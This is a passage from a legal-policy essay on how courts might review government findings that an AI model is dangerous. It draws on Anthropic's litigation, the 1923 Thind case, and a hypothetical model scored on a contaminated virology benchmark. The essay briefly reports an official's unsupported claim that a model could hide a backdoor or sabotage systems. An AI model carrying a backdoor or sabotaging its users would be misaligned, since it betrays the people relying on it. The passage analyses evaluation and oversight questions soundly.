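Anthropic could at least argue in both courts that the finding was arbitrary. It could not have made that argument against the June export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that provide for arbitrary-and-capricious review. A company that received a letter imposing such controls could still argue that the department had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. But it couldn't win by showing that officials had ignored relevant evidence, which is usually the best argument against a badly reasoned technical finding.

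Due process gives labeled organizations a little help. Since 2001, as Lin noted, the D.C. Circuit has normally required the government to disclose its unclassified evidence before it labels an organization a security threat, and to let the organization reply in writing. In 2026 the court applied this rule to Hesai, a firm the government had labeled a Chinese military company. But in such cases the court has often sent the matter back without canceling the label, so the organization still bears the consequences while it replies.

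Classified evidence is another obstacle. The supply chain law behind § 4713 lets the government submit classified material to the judges alone. In the San Francisco case, the government filed its whole record in public, so everyone could see how thin it was. But if the NSA found that a model had passed the classified cyber threshold in the June 2 executive order, a judge might be able to read the test report, while the developer's experts could not. Without their help, the judge would have trouble noticing that the test was saturated, or that the agency had credited the model with a skill when it had only used a leaked answer.

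Since the June 2 order creates no enforceable rights, a company would have to use another law to challenge something an agency did under it. It could usually do so only if the agency had taken a final action with legal consequences. Lin interpreted this requirement practically. She reviewed part of Hegseth's social media post as a binding order because in it he told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic immediately. The government later admitted that no statute allowed this. But she rejected one of Anthropic's claims against five agencies, including Commerce and NASA, because they had taken steps to drop Claude but had not clearly made a final decision. A classified finding under a framework that companies join voluntarily might have no legal consequences, even if a company postponed a release because of it.

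### Three ways to repeat the move of 1923

A US court could replace a failed capability test with something like common knowledge in at least three ways. It could read the statute's words in their ordinary sense, defer to an official's impression, or take judicial notice.

When Congress leaves words undefined, courts will almost certainly read them in their ordinary sense. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the majority in Anthropic's case used dictionary definitions for the decisive words. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes this reliance on dictionaries because the legislative history points to a different kind of threat.

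Ordinary meaning is a legitimate guide to what a law covers, but it can also make evidence irrelevant. Once the justices in *Thind* read "white" as the common man would, ethnologists' views about high-caste Indians no longer mattered. Likewise, whether Anthropic would ever sabotage anything stopped mattering when the majority read "manipulate" as "control". That reading is the closest any court has come to the reasoning in *Thind* in a case about AI, although the judges used a dictionary instead of an imaginary common man and applied its definition to facts that Anthropic admitted. If a court read "serious help" with a biological weapon to include any accurate answer about viruses, a developer could not defend itself with laboratory trials.

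A court is likely to defer to an official's impression that a model seemed dangerous when the case concerns national security. Deference is less likely when a civilian agency acts under a statute that requires a public record, because the agency must then connect the evidence to its conclusion. The result also depends on the judges, as Anthropic found. Deference may be the most harmful of the three, because the court wouldn't have to adopt the impression as its own and could truthfully say that it had only respected the official's role.

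A judge is unlikely to take formal judicial notice of what a model can do, because the fact would have to be beyond reasonable dispute, which rules out a disputed capability. A judge might take notice that a company had released a model on a certain date, but probably not that the model could help someone make a virus. A judge is more likely to rely on general beliefs about AI while interpreting a statute, without saying so or giving anyone a chance to respond. The remarks about unpredictable models and black boxes were only questions at a hearing, but a judge could easily include a belief like that in an opinion.

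### Sutherland's steps applied to an AI model

The invented law from the earlier section on disputed science requires a license for any AI model that poses a "serious risk" of helping someone make a biological weapon. If a developer argues that its model poses no such risk, and the tests conflict, Sutherland's reasoning in *Thind* might go as follows.

1. **The statute uses words of common speech.** This is plausible for "serious risk". It would be much harder to say of a technical term such as the EU's "high impact capabilities", and impossible for California's threshold, since common speech can't change how many operations a company used.

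2. **The earlier technical test was only a convenience.** Sutherland explained that "Caucasian" had been a synonym for "white" in Ozawa's case but not in general. A licensing agency could similarly say that scoring below human experts had been a handy sign of safety and was never the legal standard. This might even be sensible if the benchmark had become saturated. A developer that had planned its release around the benchmark would be in Thind's position, except that an agency has to acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for it.

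3. **The experts disagree.** They certainly do about AI and biology. But their disagreement may not matter to the case, just as the dispute over the number of races had little bearing on Thind. Experts who would set the threshold in different places might all agree that a particular model hardly helps a novice.

4. **The common man's understanding therefore decides.** The analogy is weakest here. Ordinary Americans in 1923 did use the word "white", so they had some authority over its meaning. Very few people have watched a novice try to make a virus with an AI model, and the meaning of "serious" doesn't depend on whether the novice would succeed.

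5. **The judge knows what the common man thinks.** An agency that asserted this without evidence would probably lose under ordinary review, because it needs something in its record. A judge interpreting a statute doesn't need a record, so the danger at this step comes more from courts than from agencies.

6. **Other government actions confirm the answer.** Sutherland cited the 1917 law that barred immigration from India. A court could cite an executive order or an export control as a sign that the government considers models of this sort dangerous. If officials had adopted those measures on an impression, the court would only be repeating the impression.

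So the argument would probably pass the first three steps under this law. It should fail at the fourth, but a court might still accept it. The justices had no evidence of popular belief in 1923 either, and people who have never used a model for laboratory work still have opinions about it from the news. Laypeople also have more experience with some dangers than others. Anyone can judge whether an AI imitation of a relative's voice sounds convincing, so a jury's impression of that would be quite good evidence.

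A bigger difference is that later events can test a finding about AI capability. No experiment could have shown that the justices were wrong about whether Thind was white, but if an agency finds that a model would make novices much better at growing viruses, somebody can give novices the model and a harmless version of the task and count how many succeed. Lin used later events similarly when she treated the government's dealings over Mythos as a sign that officials didn't really fear Anthropic.

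But this evidence may come too late or not at all. A court usually reviews a decision on the evidence the agency had at the time, so a developer with new trial results needs some way to reopen the case. An attack may reveal to everyone that the agency was wrong to clear a dangerous model, but if the agency restricts a harmless one, outside researchers may never get enough access to discover the mistake. A restriction should therefore include a date for reconsidering it and allow somebody independent to keep testing the model.

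### One model, two records

Suppose a company called Tarn makes a model called Heron, and the agency decides that Heron needs a license under the invented law. There is no classified evidence, and ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review applies.

In the first version of the case, the agency relies on a benchmark of 200 questions about failed virology experiments. Under the agency's published rule, a score of 70 percent or more means a serious risk. Heron got 152 right, or 76 percent. Tarn obtains the questions and finds that 60 of them were online before it trained Heron. Heron got 57 of those right, but only 95 of the other 140, or 68 percent.

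With only 140 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 76 percent, so the unleaked questions can't show which side of the cutoff Heron is on. If Tarn raised this before the decision and the agency ignored it, a court would probably send the finding back. Tarn would have found a specific error that the agency has to fix, though it would not have shown that Heron is safe.

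In the second version, the agency has given up on benchmarks. Five officials watch a demonstration for an afternoon and write a two-page memo stating that Heron's help is plainly serious. Tarn can ask what they saw, who chose the questions put to Heron, and whether they have watched other models do the same things. It may not learn much more, because courts rarely let a challenger question officials about how they reached a decision, and agencies can usually withhold internal advice. Lin considered Michael's email partly because the official record already contained strong evidence of bad faith.

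| | Benchmark record | Judgement record |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn can demand | The questions and scoring key, perhaps in confidence; the settings and number of attempts; experts' and other models' scores; the reasons for the cutoff | The memo; what the officials saw; the agency's decisions about similar models |
| Tarn can attack | Leaked questions, scoring mistakes, statistical uncertainty, the cutoff, the link between the test and laboratory work | Missing reasons, ignored evidence or alternatives, unequal treatment, bias or pretext |
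| Tarn can't easily get | Questions that the agency keeps secret | The officials' private reasoning; an error rate, since nobody has measured one |

Tarn might well win the second case too, because a two-page explanation is unlikely to be sufficient. But the agency could then write a longer memo that discusses the alternatives, answers Tarn's objections and reaches the same conclusion from the same afternoon. Tarn could not demonstrate that anything in it was wrong. After the first case, the agency would instead have to run the test again with new questions, and Heron might score below the cutoff.

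Tarn's best response to a judgement record is to submit a measurement before the agency decides. It could pay an independent group to run a small trial with novices. The agency would then have to explain why five people's impressions were more reliable than the trial. A company without the money for a trial couldn't do this. Tarn would also be in a much worse position if the law required it to prove that Heron was safe. Instead of aiming for a known benchmark score, it would have to change five officials' minds without knowing what would persuade them. As in *Morrison*, the party with the burden of proof might have no way of meeting it.

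The agency could make its judgement easier to challenge without going back to a benchmark by using structured judgement and publishing the accuracy of the same officials' earlier forecasts. If the officials had predicted that 40 percent of novices would succeed in a trial where only 5 percent did, Tarn could present that error rate to the court.

### When a bad benchmark looks open to challenge

The comparison may be too favourable to benchmarks. Suppose that after losing, the agency replaces the 60 leaked questions, tests Heron again and gets 73 percent. Tarn sues again, and this time the court upholds the finding. Tarn has had a full opportunity to contest the finding, but the parties argued only about leaked questions and percentages, and nobody settled whether a model that scores 73 percent helps a novice make anything.

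Judges may also give a number more weight than it deserves, and they usually defer most to technical predictions at the frontiers of science. Lin didn't need to be an engineer to see that Michael's four-page memo offered no evidence of a backdoor. She might have had more trouble seeing this if he had attached four hundred pages of test results that measured the wrong thing. On this view, an openly stated opinion is safer because everyone can see that it is an opinion.

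This objection is right about the courtroom, but a bad benchmark is still easier to correct in the long run than an official's impression. Researchers outside the case can compare the benchmark's scores with the results of laboratory trials. If high scores do not predict success, that result undermines every finding based on the benchmark, including the one about Heron, whereas discrediting one official's impression of Heron does very little to discredit the next official's impression of another model.

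The reply holds only if the agency discloses how the benchmark works and somebody has run a trial to compare it with. Otherwise, a developer that loses on a benchmark is hardly better off than one that loses on an opinion. It may be worse off, because the judge is more likely to believe that somebody has measured the danger.
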